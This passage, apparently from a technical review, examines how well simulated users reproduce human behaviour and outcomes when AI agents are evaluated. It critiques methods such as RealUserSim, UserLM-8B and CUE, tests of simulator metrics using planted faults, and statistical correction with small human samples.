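A simulator can easily resemble people without giving the right results, or the reverse. One that writes in flawless sentences looks artificial, but most agents can still handle its requests. The agent may cancel the wrong booking, though, if a simulator types convincingly like a hurried customer but loses track of which of two bookings to cancel.

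### Making simulated users more lifelike

One way to make a simulator more lifelike is to copy the habits of real people. For *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) selected 21,637 WildChat conversations and had GPT-4o write profiles of 7,275 users. Each profile contains up to 15 commands, with examples from the person's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" when hesitating, with the example "hmm i think the older people".

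The researchers then simulated 600 of the conversations again, with GPT-4o as the user, the assistant and the judge. The judge decided whether each simulated user matched the original on five points:

| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and mood | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Language style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| How the user shares information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
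| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge raises both averages. On the other four points, the match rate rose from 6.9% to 33.3%, which still left two-thirds of the judgements as mismatches. It is hard to say how bad that is without a human comparison, such as how often the judge would match two conversations by the same person.

The test was also easier than predicting how someone will behave in a new conversation. For 530 of the 600 conversations, the profile drew partly on the conversation the simulator had to match. Zhu and colleagues removed quotations from that conversation but kept the commands based on it.

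They also found that simulator models exaggerate handwritten personality instructions. Some τ-bench tasks include lines such as "You are extremely distraught". Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was upset. GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them. Removing the instructions raised the average retail success rate from 61.4% to 68.4%, and by as much as 16.7 points for one simulator model. Personality instructions can therefore make a benchmark harder by an amount that depends on which model plays the customer.

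Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained a dedicated user model instead. Assistant training teaches a model to write the reply to a person's message. They reversed the roles:

1. They removed near-duplicates from WildChat's English conversations, leaving 384,336, and had GPT-4o summarise what each user wanted in general terms.
2. They trained a model to write the user's first message from that summary, and each later message from the summary and the conversation so far.
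3. They taught it to produce a special marker where the real user had stopped.

The researchers started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has no assistant training. User models trained from it predicted people's messages better than those trained from the assistant version. They also split the data by person, so the test conversations came from users who were not in the training data.

An AI-text detector rated opening messages from the resulting model, UserLM-8B, 80% likely to be human on average, compared with 90% for real people's messages and 3% for those from GPT-4o, a prompted assistant. UserLM-8B was also better at recognising when a real user would end the conversation, scoring 64 out of 100, while prompted assistants scored between 1 and 15.

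### Lower success rates without a human reference

Both kinds of lifelike simulated user lowered success rates. When GPT-4o helped with maths and programming tasks, it scored 74.6% with GPT-4o also playing the user and 57.4% with UserLM-8B. On τ-bench, giving simulated customers real people's profiles lowered a GPT-4.1 agent's success rate by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, averaged over six simulator models.

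Naous et al. and Zhu et al. interpret the lower scores as more realistic. But no people attempted the tasks in either experiment, so the human success rate could be close to the lower figure, the higher one or neither. The τ-bench difference is also small compared with random variation. When the researchers assigned profiles to tasks at random three times, the highest and lowest success rates differed by 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 on retail tasks for a typical simulator.

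Some of the added difficulty probably came from simulators garbling the task. UserLM-8B often made demands that the task didn't contain, such as a particular function name. In one airline task, the customer was supposed to cancel two specific bookings, but a simulator with a terse profile wrote "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancelled four. A terse real customer would still know which trips to cancel. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake, because it gave the profile's style the highest priority.

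### Comparing resemblance with outcomes

Kantharuban and Mueller tested these methods against human results, along with their own, which they call Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE). It works as follows:

1. For each training conversation, four language models write what they would have said in the user's place. GPT-5.4 Mini compares their replies, and the conversations of five other people, with what the user actually wrote. It then proposes commands that capture the differences, such as "Use short, casual fragments and keep replies very brief."
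2. An encoder learns to turn a whole conversation into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents the user's behaviour and style. The training discourages it from recording the subject matter.
3. A small language model learns to turn the numbers into up to 15 commands.
4. The simulator model receives those commands, eight examples of how similar people write, and the ordinary task instructions.

Researchers can use CUE to replay a known person's session by encoding the original conversation. They can also create a new simulated user by generating a list of numbers that resembles those from the training conversations. The training used no information about whether an agent succeeded.

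Kantharuban and Mueller took their human results from the 483 conversations that remained from the study by Xuhui Zhou et al., in which three people attempted each task with a GPT-5.2 agent. They ran the same agent with three simulator models. They compared their method with RealUserSim profiles, UserLM-8B, another trained user model called USP, and the automatically searched personas of Chopra and colleagues. They also ran each simulator model with no persona.

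Claude Sonnet 5 judged which of two conversations was the human one. The Turing-test score in the table is the distance between its choices and an even split, so 0 means that it couldn't tell and 0.5 means that it was always right or always wrong. The paired outcome score checks whether the agent succeeded with the simulated customer in the same episodes as with the real one. It uses the F1 measure, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

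$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

For successes, $P$ is the share of simulated successes in which the person also succeeded, and $R$ is the share of the people's successes that the simulation reproduced. The paired score averages the F1 for successes and the F1 for failures. A simulator that had the right number of successes but assigned them to episodes at random would score about 0.5. These are the results with GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulator, replaying the original episodes:

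| Persona | Turing-test score (lower is better) | Agent's success rate | Paired outcome score | Failures caused by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 70% | 0.56 | 29% |
| Searched personas | 0.09 | 39% | 0.51 | 53% |
| RealUserSim profile | 0.24 | 50% | 0.56 | 65% |
| CUE | 0.18 | 70% | 0.57 | 31% |
| Real people | | 61% | | 21% |

The searched personas were the hardest to tell from people, but the agent's success rate with them was 22 points lower than with real people. The judge almost always spotted the simulator with no persona, but the agent's success rate with it was only 9 points too high. CUE made the simulator look much more human but didn't bring the agent's success rate any closer to its rate with real people.

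Each resemblance check also had a different method in first place. The searched personas did best on the Turing test, RealUserSim profiles came closest to the particular person they imitated, and CUE best covered the range of human behaviour. A researcher choosing a simulator by resemblance would have had to decide which kind of resemblance mattered. On the success rate, none of the three methods clearly beat using no persona.

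With Llama 3.1 8B, the simulator with no persona reached 40%, the closest to the human rate, while CUE reached 26% and UserLM-8B 22%. The simulated user caused 75% of the failures with UserLM-8B, so it is less likely that UserLM-8B lowers scores just by being realistically difficult. However, UserLM-8B was trained on chats with ChatGPT and may do better in such chats than in customer service.

Apart from CUE, only one persona method in one setting produced a success rate closer to the human rate than using no persona did. That was randomly drawn RealUserSim profiles with GPT-5.4 Mini, where the agent succeeded 56% of the time. But the simulated customer caused 59% of the failures, so the success rate was close to the human rate partly because the customer's mistakes made up for failures that were missing elsewhere.

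CUE clearly beat having no persona only with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, where the reported success rates were 73% with CUE and 40% with no persona. The 40% is hard to reconcile with other figures in the study. Over three runs of each episode, the agent failed with both the person and the no-persona simulator 212 times. Given failure rates of 39% with the person and 60% with the simulator, chance alone would produce about 340 such cases. A no-persona success rate near 70% would fit both the 212 shared failures and the reported paired score of 0.56, and it would mean CUE was no more accurate than having no persona. The 40% could still be right if the count of shared failures leaves out many unlabelled ones.

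The comparison was probably unfair to some rivals. CUE had eight example messages, while RealUserSim had none in the replays, and Zhu and colleagues warn that commands without examples can produce caricatures. In one retail episode, the stored record for the searched personas described a customer seeking an airline refund. Mix-ups like that could lower success rates regardless of how human the persona seems. They don't explain why CUE failed to beat the plain simulator with two of the three models.

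The paired scores of 0.56 and 0.57 look poor, but they are hard to judge without knowing how closely two people's results would match. Two people attempting the same task often get different results, and researchers could calculate how often from the three attempts at each task. Kantharuban and Mueller give a human comparison for a separate writing test, in which a language model graded documents from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the grades for documents written with CUE users differed from the human ones by 2.21 points on average, compared with 5.80 for RealUserSim. The grades for documents by two people on the same task differed by 0.85 to 1.48 points.

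### Failing for the same reason

In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange some earbuds for the cheapest suitable pair already in the same order. The human participant forgot that the pair had to be in the order and approved a cheaper one from elsewhere in the shop. The CUE simulator, replaying that person's session, mentioned this condition at first but then accepted the same wrong pair. Without a persona, the simulator chose correctly.

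Three other methods also produced a failure. The RealUserSim customer invented an order number, UserLM-8B gave item numbers that didn't exist, and USP couldn't establish who the customer was. If we compared only success and failure, all three would count as agreeing with the human episode, although the agent didn't exchange anything in any of them.

CUE's match may have been partly luck, because the exchange succeeded in its other two runs of the task. To measure such matches more generally, Kantharuban and Mueller sorted failures into 16 categories, such as wrong payment methods and customers who stopped too soon. GPT-5.6 Terra assigned the labels, and a researcher reviewed three batches of 100. The researcher corrected only one label in the last batch, but had seen the model's labels first, which makes agreement more likely.

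When the agent was at fault with both the person and the simulator, CUE with GPT-5.4 Mini scored 0.24 for reproducing the type of failure, compared with 0.16 for no persona. Each score comes from only about 70 such pairs, and the 95% intervals (0.15 to 0.31 and 0.09 to 0.21) overlap. CUE had also read the completed human conversation, which might contain traces of what went wrong. The researchers showed that giving CUE another person's session made its conversations less like the original person's, but they don't report the same test for outcomes.

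### Reacting to an unfamiliar system

Developers often use a simulator to test an agent that no one has used yet. If the simulator has learned only how people respond to an older, better agent, it may stay patient when real people would give up. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) tested this with 897 paid participants, who shopped for clothes to suit their own tastes.

A helpful assistant handled about 80% of the shopping tasks, and a deliberately bad one handled the rest. The bad assistant misread keywords, offered irrelevant fun facts and searched the catalogue poorly. People reported frustration more often with the bad assistant than with the helpful one (0.16 compared with 0.06) and satisfaction less often (0.23 compared with 0.38).

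The researchers compared three simulators built on Gemini models. One had only a prompt, another also saw three similar human conversations at each turn, and the last was fine-tuned on human conversations. For the main test, the examples and training data came only from conversations with the helpful assistant. All three simulators then talked to the bad one. The table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between simulated and human behaviour,

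$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{people}}(x)-F_{\text{simulated}}(x)\right|,$$

where $F(x)$ is the share of conversations with a value of $x$ or less. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

| | Prompt only | With human examples | Fine-tuned | Two samples of people (helpful assistant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | 0.872 | 0.649 | 0.436 | 0.033 |
| Number of words | 0.755 | 0.557 | 0.154 | 0.045 |
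| Accepted recommendations | 0.201 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Greetings and thanks | 0.068 | 0.147 | 0.177 | 0.079 |

Human data clearly helped the simulators with an assistant they hadn't seen, although the length of their conversations was still far from human. But the fine-tuned simulator was closer to people on eight of 11 measures than a version that had also been trained on conversations with the bad assistant. Relevant training data shouldn't make a simulator worse, so chance differences between training runs may be large.

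A simulator that always acted irritable could also do well on this test. A more informative test would compare how much each simulator changes between the two assistants with how much people change.

The fine-tuned simulator adapted fairly well, but a classifier trained to spot simulated conversations gave all three simulators an average score of 0.004, where 1 means certainly human. A much simpler program that looked only at words and word pairs was right 92% of the time, so much of the difference could be detected from vocabulary. These scores don't measure whether the difference would affect outcomes for people or agents. Meshi and Goldman (2026) say in *ConvApparel*, a Google Research summary of the work, that it is still unknown how lifelike a simulator must be to train a good agent.

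### Fitting a simulator to what people achieve

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer 396 multiple-choice questions about maths, physics and moral dilemmas with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. When the models received the full questions directly, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people consulted the models straight away and to 5 when they tried each question themselves first.

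People sometimes left out part of the question. They also sometimes caught a model's mistakes, and the weaker model had more chances to benefit from this because it made more of them. A simulated user that pasted in every question and copied every answer would therefore exaggerate the difference between the models. It would also poorly predict how accurate people are on individual questions. The correlation between the models' accuracy on their own and the accuracy of people using them was only about 0.45, and it should have been 0.88 to 0.94 if the two accuracies were really the same.

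Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a simulated user on part of this data. On questions it had not trained on, fine-tuning raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy by 0.22 to 0.26. This is encouraging because it concerns what people achieved with the models, not how human the messages looked. But the test used the same two models, so it doesn't show how well the simulator would predict results with a third. Someone choosing between models would learn more from checking whether the simulator reproduces the smaller gap of 5 to 9 points.

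### A procedure for checking a simulator

1. Before looking at the human results, decide whether the simulator has to estimate a success rate or compare agents, and how large an error would be acceptable. Fix the simulator model and its prompt at this stage.

2. Use separate people for building and testing the simulator. Splitting conversations at random isn't enough, because one person may have several. ConvApparel's 897 participants produced 4,146 conversations, so its two random samples of people probably had participants in common, which would make people look more alike than they are. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) describes a second ConvApparel dataset collected in the same way, which could test simulators built on the first if different people took part.

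3. Choose tasks of mixed difficulty, and sort them using different runs from those that will be scored. Report the calibration error as well as the overall success rate.

4. Have people use at least two systems, and keep one of them out of the data used to build the simulator. A deliberately bad system shows whether simulated users lose patience when people do. If the simulator will have to separate good systems from one another, include two that are close in quality as well.

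5. Have several people attempt each task with each system, and report the human ceiling beside every score. If everyone has a 60% chance of succeeding at a task, two people get the same result only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). With a 90% chance, they do so 82% of the time. Agreement of 55% would therefore be as good as could be expected on the first task and poor on the second. Report the success rate too, because a simulator with which the agent always succeeded would agree with people 60% of the time on the first task, which is above the ceiling.

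6. Read a sample of failures from both groups and assign causes without knowing whether a person or a model played the user. If most simulated failures come from invented order numbers or forgotten instructions, fix those faults before using the success rate, even if it matches the human one.

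## Whether the checks detect a bad simulator

A good score on a check is reassuring only if a bad simulator would have scored lower. That is hard to verify with an ordinary simulator, because nobody knows exactly what is wrong with it. Hengguang Zhou et al. therefore planted known faults in a simulator, one at a time, replayed the same sessions with and without each fault, and recorded whether each quality measure fell.

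### Ten planted faults

The sessions came from real people who had worked with an agent to produce something, such as an app, a game or a document.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a profile of each real user from the recorded session. It covered what the person wanted, their requirements, how they wrote and what would satisfy them.
2. GPT-5.6 Terra played that person with a new agent. It began with the person's real opening message and could inspect the agent's files. The replay ended when the simulated user stopped or had sent 30 messages.
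3. The researchers ran a second replay with the same opening message, files and agent, but changed the simulator's profile, instructions or message limit to plant a fault.
4. They scored both replays and subtracted one score from the other. A measure caught the fault if the 95% interval for the average drop lay entirely above zero.

They tested four earlier sets of measures. SimulatorArena, by Dou and colleagues, includes grades for how closely the simulated user's writing and interaction style match the real person's. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether each message fits the user's profile, goal and background knowledge. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark built from recorded sessions, measures how many of the real user's requests the simulated user repeats and how often it corrects the agent. The fourth set was the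 behavioural part of the User-Sim Index. They credited a set with detecting a fault if any one of its measures caught it.

| Planted fault | What the simulated user does | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's errors and praises it more warmly | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Lasting dissatisfaction | Stays critical because its profile treats annoyance with the original agent as a character trait | Caught | Caught | Caught |
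| Approving broken work | Accepts work with errors or missing parts | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Stopping early | Sends about half as many messages as the real user, or fewer | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in its first two messages | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Different goal | Steers towards a related product, such as a case analysis instead of a court petition | Missed | Caught | Missed |
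| Forgotten requirements | Loses its list of requirements, apart from any in the opening message | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Different style | Writes formally instead of casually, for example | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Debugging | Diagnoses problems and suggests fixes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Different language | Switches to Chinese if the real user wrote English, and otherwise to English | Caught | Caught | Missed |

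SimulatorArena detected six faults, VISTA five and SWE-Together six. The User-Sim Index detected none, but its test was harder. Its behavioural score describes a whole group of conversations, so Hengguang Zhou et al. could test it only on groups of 100 sessions. The other sets could also detect faults by comparing individual replays. On groups alone, Hengguang Zhou et al.'s own population measures detected only two of the eight faults that don't target comparisons between agents.

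Counting a drop in any single measure as a detection also favours sets with many measures. With eight independent measures, chance would produce at least one apparent detection 18% of the time, compared with 2.5% for one measure. Most of the detections were too clear for this to matter. SWE-Together's detection of forgotten requirements is an exception, since the drop was 0.018 and the lower end of its interval was 0.001.

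A set of checks can also count as detecting a bad simulator without revealing what is wrong with it. When the simulated user approved broken work, SimulatorArena's grade for writing style fell by 0.10 points, which counted as a detection, but its rating of the interaction rose by about a full point. A researcher would have learned that the simulator wrote a little less like the real person, but not that it accepted bad work.

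### Why the measures missed favouritism

Favouritism is the fault most likely to make a researcher choose the wrong agent, and none of the four sets caught it. One reason is that it doesn't look wrong in a single conversation, since plenty of real people are friendly and forgive mistakes. It shows only when someone compares how the same simulated user treats different agents, and most of these measures score one conversation at a time.

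The bias was even harder to detect because it changed only the favoured agent's replays, which left fewer pairs to compare than for most other faults. But more data would not have fixed every measure. The combined scores of both SimulatorArena and SWE-Together were higher with the biased simulator than with the unbiased one, when they should have been lower.

Even the undamaged simulator sometimes failed to tell agents apart. One real user had asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. In the replays, one agent delivered two image files, while another delivered only text prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

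### Faults that raise a simulator's score

Making the simulated user approve broken work raised the combined score on three of the four sets of checks. Counting ties as half, the undamaged replay scored higher in only 34% of pairs with SimulatorArena's checks, 37% with VISTA's and 29% with SWE-Together's.

The problem with SWE-Together comes partly from using its measure for a new purpose. Wu and colleagues count each explicit correction as 1 and each gentler nudge as 0.2. They designed the count to grade agents, on the theory that a better agent needs less correcting. Hengguang Zhou et al. used it to grade simulators and still treated a lower count as better. A simulated user who accepts everything therefore scores very well. The planted fault lowered the count by about seven per session, which was scored as an improvement.

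VISTA's measures have a different weakness, which is that Lu and colleagues check each message against the simulator's own instructions, not against what a real person did. A satisfied customer who moves on to the next request contradicts nothing in the profile. Complaints contain more specific claims, so they probably give the judge more chances to find an inconsistency.

Comparing simulated users with real ones doesn't prevent the problem either, as the early-stopping fault shows. The undamaged simulator sent more messages than real people did. Cutting its sessions short brought their length closer to that of real sessions and made the mix of complaints, requests and other messages more realistic. One length measure divides the smaller average number of messages by the larger. If real users send 10 messages on average and the undamaged simulator sends 25, the simulator scores 40 out of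 100. A damaged version that stops after five messages would score 50, even though its users leave halfway through the work.

In the actual test, early stopping raised the score for the mix of messages by 18 points out of 100. SWE-Together detected the fault because it measures the share of the real user's requests that the simulated user also made, which fell by 0.18.

### Three levels of measurement

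Hengguang Zhou et al. then built their own set of measures, which works at three levels.

**Agreement with a reference ranking.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 labels each of the user's reactions to the agent's work. Acceptances and the decision to stop count in the agent's favour, while corrections and rejections count against it:

$$\text{satisfaction} = N_{\text{accept}} + N_{\text{stop}} - N_{\text{correct}} - N_{\text{reject}}.$$

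The researchers divide each agent's total by the number of reactions, rank the agents by the result, and use Kendall's correlation to compare this ranking with a reference ranking.

Four measures compare simulated users with real users as groups. They cover the mix of message types, basic statistics such as message length, how much more often users respond negatively after an error, and how much of the information in a session comes from the user.

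**Single sessions.** Language models check whether each simulated user kept the real person's goal, requirements, writing style and standards for judging the work.

Together, these measures caught all ten faults, which no earlier set did, but Hengguang Zhou et al. both chose the faults and designed the measures. Several measures closely match a fault; for example, one checks whether the user kept their requirements, and one fault deletes the requirements. Other researchers might have chosen faults that this set misses.

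Favouritism was also detected only narrowly. The bias lowered the correlation with the reference ranking by 0.04, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08. SimulatorArena's ranking measure fell by 0.03, but its interval touched zero, so that counted as a miss. With nine agents, as in the researchers' later test of simulators, swapping one pair changes the correlation by 0.056, which is more than the average effect of the bias.

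The session measures can also penalise a simulator for adapting sensibly. One person who wanted to start a YouTube channel liked the agent's idea of covering alternate history. In the replay with a different agent, the simulated user chose internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks for keeping the goal, while the new measure recorded a major change. Hengguang Zhou et al. present this as a failure that the older measures did not detect. But the real person had chosen from one agent's suggestions, and might well have chosen differently with another agent.

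### Separating good simulations from faulty ones

Even if faulty simulations score lower on average, the score may not be reliable enough to filter them out. The detection test compares two replays of the same session, so differences in difficulty cancel out. A researcher filtering a mixed collection has no such pairs, and a faulty replay of an easy session may score higher than a sound replay of a hard one.

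Hengguang Zhou et al. measured this with the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sound item scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{sound}} > S_{\text{faulty}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(S_{\text{sound}} = S_{\text{faulty}}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. Below 0.5, the measure tends to prefer the faulty items. For the results below, each item was a set of sessions, and the researchers varied the share of replays that contained the fault:

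| Share of faulty replays | Favouritism: new ranking measure | Favouritism: best earlier measure | Approving broken work: new message-type measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 25% | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The ranking measure detects favouritism well when every sampled replay contains it, but barely when only one in ten does. With a threshold that accepted 5% of the faulty sets, it accepted 98% of the sound sets in the first case and 4% in the second. Choosing sets at random at the same rate would have accepted 5% of the sound sets.

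A simulator that prefers its own model would probably do so in every conversation, so the 100% row is more relevant to that bias. But natural favouritism is likely to be milder than an explicit instruction to excuse an agent's mistakes, and the test doesn't cover a slight bias present in every session.

The last column shows that sets in which half the simulated users approved broken work usually looked more realistic than sets in which none did. This could happen if the undamaged simulator complained too much. Suppose that 25% of real users' messages are complaints, compared with 40% of the undamaged simulator's and none of the damaged one's. The measure adds up the overlap between the simulated and real shares of each message type. With two types, complaints and other messages, the undamaged simulator scores 25 + 60 = 85. A half-and-half mixture has 20% complaints and scores 20 + 75 = 95,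 while the fully damaged simulator scores 75. The mixture scores highest, even though half its users accept anything, because their lack of complaints offsets the other half's excess.

Detecting faults in individual sessions was also difficult. Across the five faults that affect single sessions, the best new measure had an AUROC of 0.62 for telling undamaged replays from damaged ones, compared with 0.55 for the best earlier measures. Hengguang Zhou et al. also report 0.90 for telling real sessions from damaged replays, but this is weaker evidence of fault detection because a measure can do well by recognising simulated users in general, whether or not they have a planted fault.

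People also struggled to pick the damaged replay from a pair. Two raters were right 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half right. The figure was 53% for favouritism and exactly 50% for front-loading. The undamaged replays had plenty of natural faults, which may have made the planted ones hard to notice. In one undamaged replay, the simulated user gave up on the real user's app and asked for a calculator, without any instruction to change the goal. The measures therefore had to detect an extra fault in a simulator that was already imperfect.

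### Six simulators compared

Hengguang Zhou et al. also applied their measures to six simulators that had not been deliberately damaged. They used 351 real sessions in 23 languages, and nine agents for the rankings. Three simulators used their own method of giving a model a detailed user profile. The others used the methods of SimulatorArena and τ²-bench, and the specially trained MIMESIS-9B. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the three levels:

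| Simulator | Ranking | Population | Single sessions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile method, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena method, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile method, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile method, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator led at all three levels. The SimulatorArena method ranked the agents best, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67, while Sonnet 5 had the highest overall score but a correlation of only 0.44. Of the 36 possible pairs of the nine agents, the SimulatorArena method put 6 in the wrong order and Sonnet 5 put 10. A researcher choosing between agents would therefore have reason to prefer the SimulatorArena method despite its slightly lower overall score, although a difference of four pairs could be due to chance.

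Across the six simulators, the rank correlation between population scores and ranking scores is about zero. Six simulators are too few to establish that the scores are unrelated, but the result fits Kantharuban and Mueller's finding that resemblance does not always predict outcomes. The table can't show which method is best, because the simulators differ in both method and underlying model.

The reference ranking is another weak point. It comes from about 1,000 other real sessions per agent, but the people in those sessions didn't rank the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inferred their satisfaction from their messages, and the same model labelled the simulated users' reactions. If it tends to label neutral replies to one agent as approval, it may make the same mistake in both sets, and the two rankings will agree more than they should. A reference based on people's own ratings would avoid this.

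All eight researchers list Arena as an affiliation. Arena publishes leaderboards of AI models and agents and has an interest in how people evaluate them, so outside researchers have good reason to repeat the test with their own choice of faults, judge and reference ranking.

### Planting the difference in the agent

Researchers can also keep the simulator fixed and test it on two agents, one of which should clearly be better. *An Exploration of Tester-based Evaluation of User Simulators* (2021) proposed such a test for search, using retrieval systems with an expected pattern of performance. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) did something similar with coding agents.

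They took 89 recorded sessions and had a language model find actions that the real user had objected to, such as a change the user later undid. One agent had instructions to repeat those actions and another had instructions to avoid them. A useful simulator should give the second agent the better result. The score multiplied the percentage of goals met by

$$\frac{n_{\text{real}}+1}{n_{\text{simulated}}+1},$$

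where each $n$ is the number of messages the user sent after the opening request. An agent that met 80% of the goals but needed nine follow-up messages, when the real user had sent four, would score 80 × 5/10 = 40.

| Simulator | Similarity to real replies (0–100) | How often the better agent won |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-WhatIf | 49.1 | 66.3% |
| SWE-Together | 45.9 | 55.6% |
| Model given the user's goals | 25.6 | 55.1% |
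| SWE-INTERACT | 33.2 | 50.6% |

Only SWE-WhatIf favoured the better agent reliably enough to rule out chance. SWE-Together's simulator scored nearly as high on similarity, and the two scores were almost equal (44.7 and 45.1) when Kim and colleagues reworded the sessions. A researcher who checked only similarity would have had little reason to prefer one over the other.

SWE-Together's simulator follows a script based on the real user's messages. When the new agent did something unexpected, the script often had no suitable reply, so the simulated user accepted the work or told the agent to continue. Kim and colleagues found at least one such passive message in 96% of SWE-Together's replays, compared with 6% for SWE-WhatIf.

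Like Hengguang Zhou et al., Kim and colleagues designed both the test and the simulator that won it, SWE-WhatIf. Their simulator also works from a list of what the real user accepted and rejected, which suits a test built from the user's objections. They didn't test directly whether SWE-WhatIf's lead over the other simulators was larger than chance would produce. Even when one agent was instructed to repeat known mistakes, the better agent won only about two-thirds of the time.

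## Correcting simulated results with a small human sample

Developers can get an accurate comparison from an inaccurate simulator by having people do some of the same tasks, measuring how far the simulated results are from the human ones, and subtracting that difference from the simulated results.

### Replacing people or correcting the simulator

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two uses of human data. In what they call heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human results match in one study, then use the simulator alone in related studies. In statistical calibration, they collect some human data in the new study itself and use it to remove the simulator's error.

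Hullman and colleagues accept the first use for exploration, such as deciding which of many designs to test on people. They argue that it can't support a firm conclusion about human behaviour, because researchers would have to establish that the simulator model never saw the test material in training and that its errors are unrelated to whatever the researchers are comparing. Both are hard to establish. The first matters because a model that matches published studies may only have memorized them.

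High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. A regression on those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. In a comparison of agents, the equivalent problem is an error that affects only one system. A close match between simulated and human results on another system can't rule out such an error.

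Exploring ideas with simulated people has risks too. In the replication project by Cui and colleagues, language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A developer who screened ideas this way would keep many that don't work.

### Estimating the error and subtracting it

For each task, let $h$ be agent B's result with people minus agent A's, and let $s$ be the same difference with simulated users. The average human difference equals the average simulated difference plus the average of $h-s$. Simulation can estimate the first part cheaply over a large number of tasks $N$, so people are needed only for the second part, on a smaller number $n$:

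$$\hat{\Delta}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-s_i).$$

In the earlier invented example, A succeeded with 60% of real customers and B with 64%, but with simulated customers A succeeded 78% of the time and B 74%, which puts B 4 points behind. If, on the tasks that people also did, B's lead over A is on average 8 points higher with people than with simulated customers, the corrected estimate is −4 + 8, which puts B 4 points ahead.

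This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) traces its logic to older survey methods that combined a human sample with a model's predictions. The simulator can be biased. If it favours A by an extra 5 points on every task, the first average falls by 5 and the second rises by 5, so the estimate doesn't change.

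When the two sets of tasks are separate, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\Delta})=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{h-s}^2}{n}.$$

Running more simulations shrinks only the first term. The second term depends on how much the simulator's error varies from task to task, not on its average size. A simulator that is always wrong by the same amount is therefore easier to correct than one that is right on average but has errors that vary widely.

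Suppose that people do 600 tasks with both agents and simulated users do 10,000. The human and simulated differences each have a standard deviation of 60 points across tasks, and they correlate at 0.7. The variance of $h-s$ is then 2 × (1 − 0.7) × 60² = 2,160, and the variance of the corrected estimate is 3,600/10,000 + 2,160/600 = 3.96. Its standard error is 2.0 points, so the 95% interval for B's lead runs from 0.1 to 7.9 points. The 600 human tasks alone would give an interval from −0.8 to 8.8 points, which includes zero, so B might not be better.

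The method assumes that researchers choose the tasks for human testing at random from those in the simulation. Suppose A benefits from talkative simulated customers only when a task requires an order number, and the researchers give people only tasks that don't. The researchers would find almost nothing to correct, and A would stay ahead. A random draw can favour some kinds of task if the researchers know each task's chance of being selected and weight the results accordingly.

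The simulator also must not have been fitted to the human results used for the correction. If developers adjust its prompt until it matches people on those 600 tasks, its error will be smaller on those tasks than on the rest. They need separate human data for improving the simulator and correcting its results. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried different ways of dividing 1,000 human answers between the two purposes. The error was lowest when they used 200 to fine-tune the simulator and 800 for the correction.

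### When the correction saves human data

If simulation is unlimited and the human and simulated differences have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the variance of the corrected estimate is $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2/n$. With human data alone, the variance is $\sigma^2/n$, so the correction improves precision only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. Below that, subtracting the simulated results adds more noise than it removes.

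A weight $\lambda$ on the simulated results avoids this problem:

$$\hat{\Delta}_\lambda=\bar{h}_n+\lambda(\bar{s}_N-\bar{s}_n).$$

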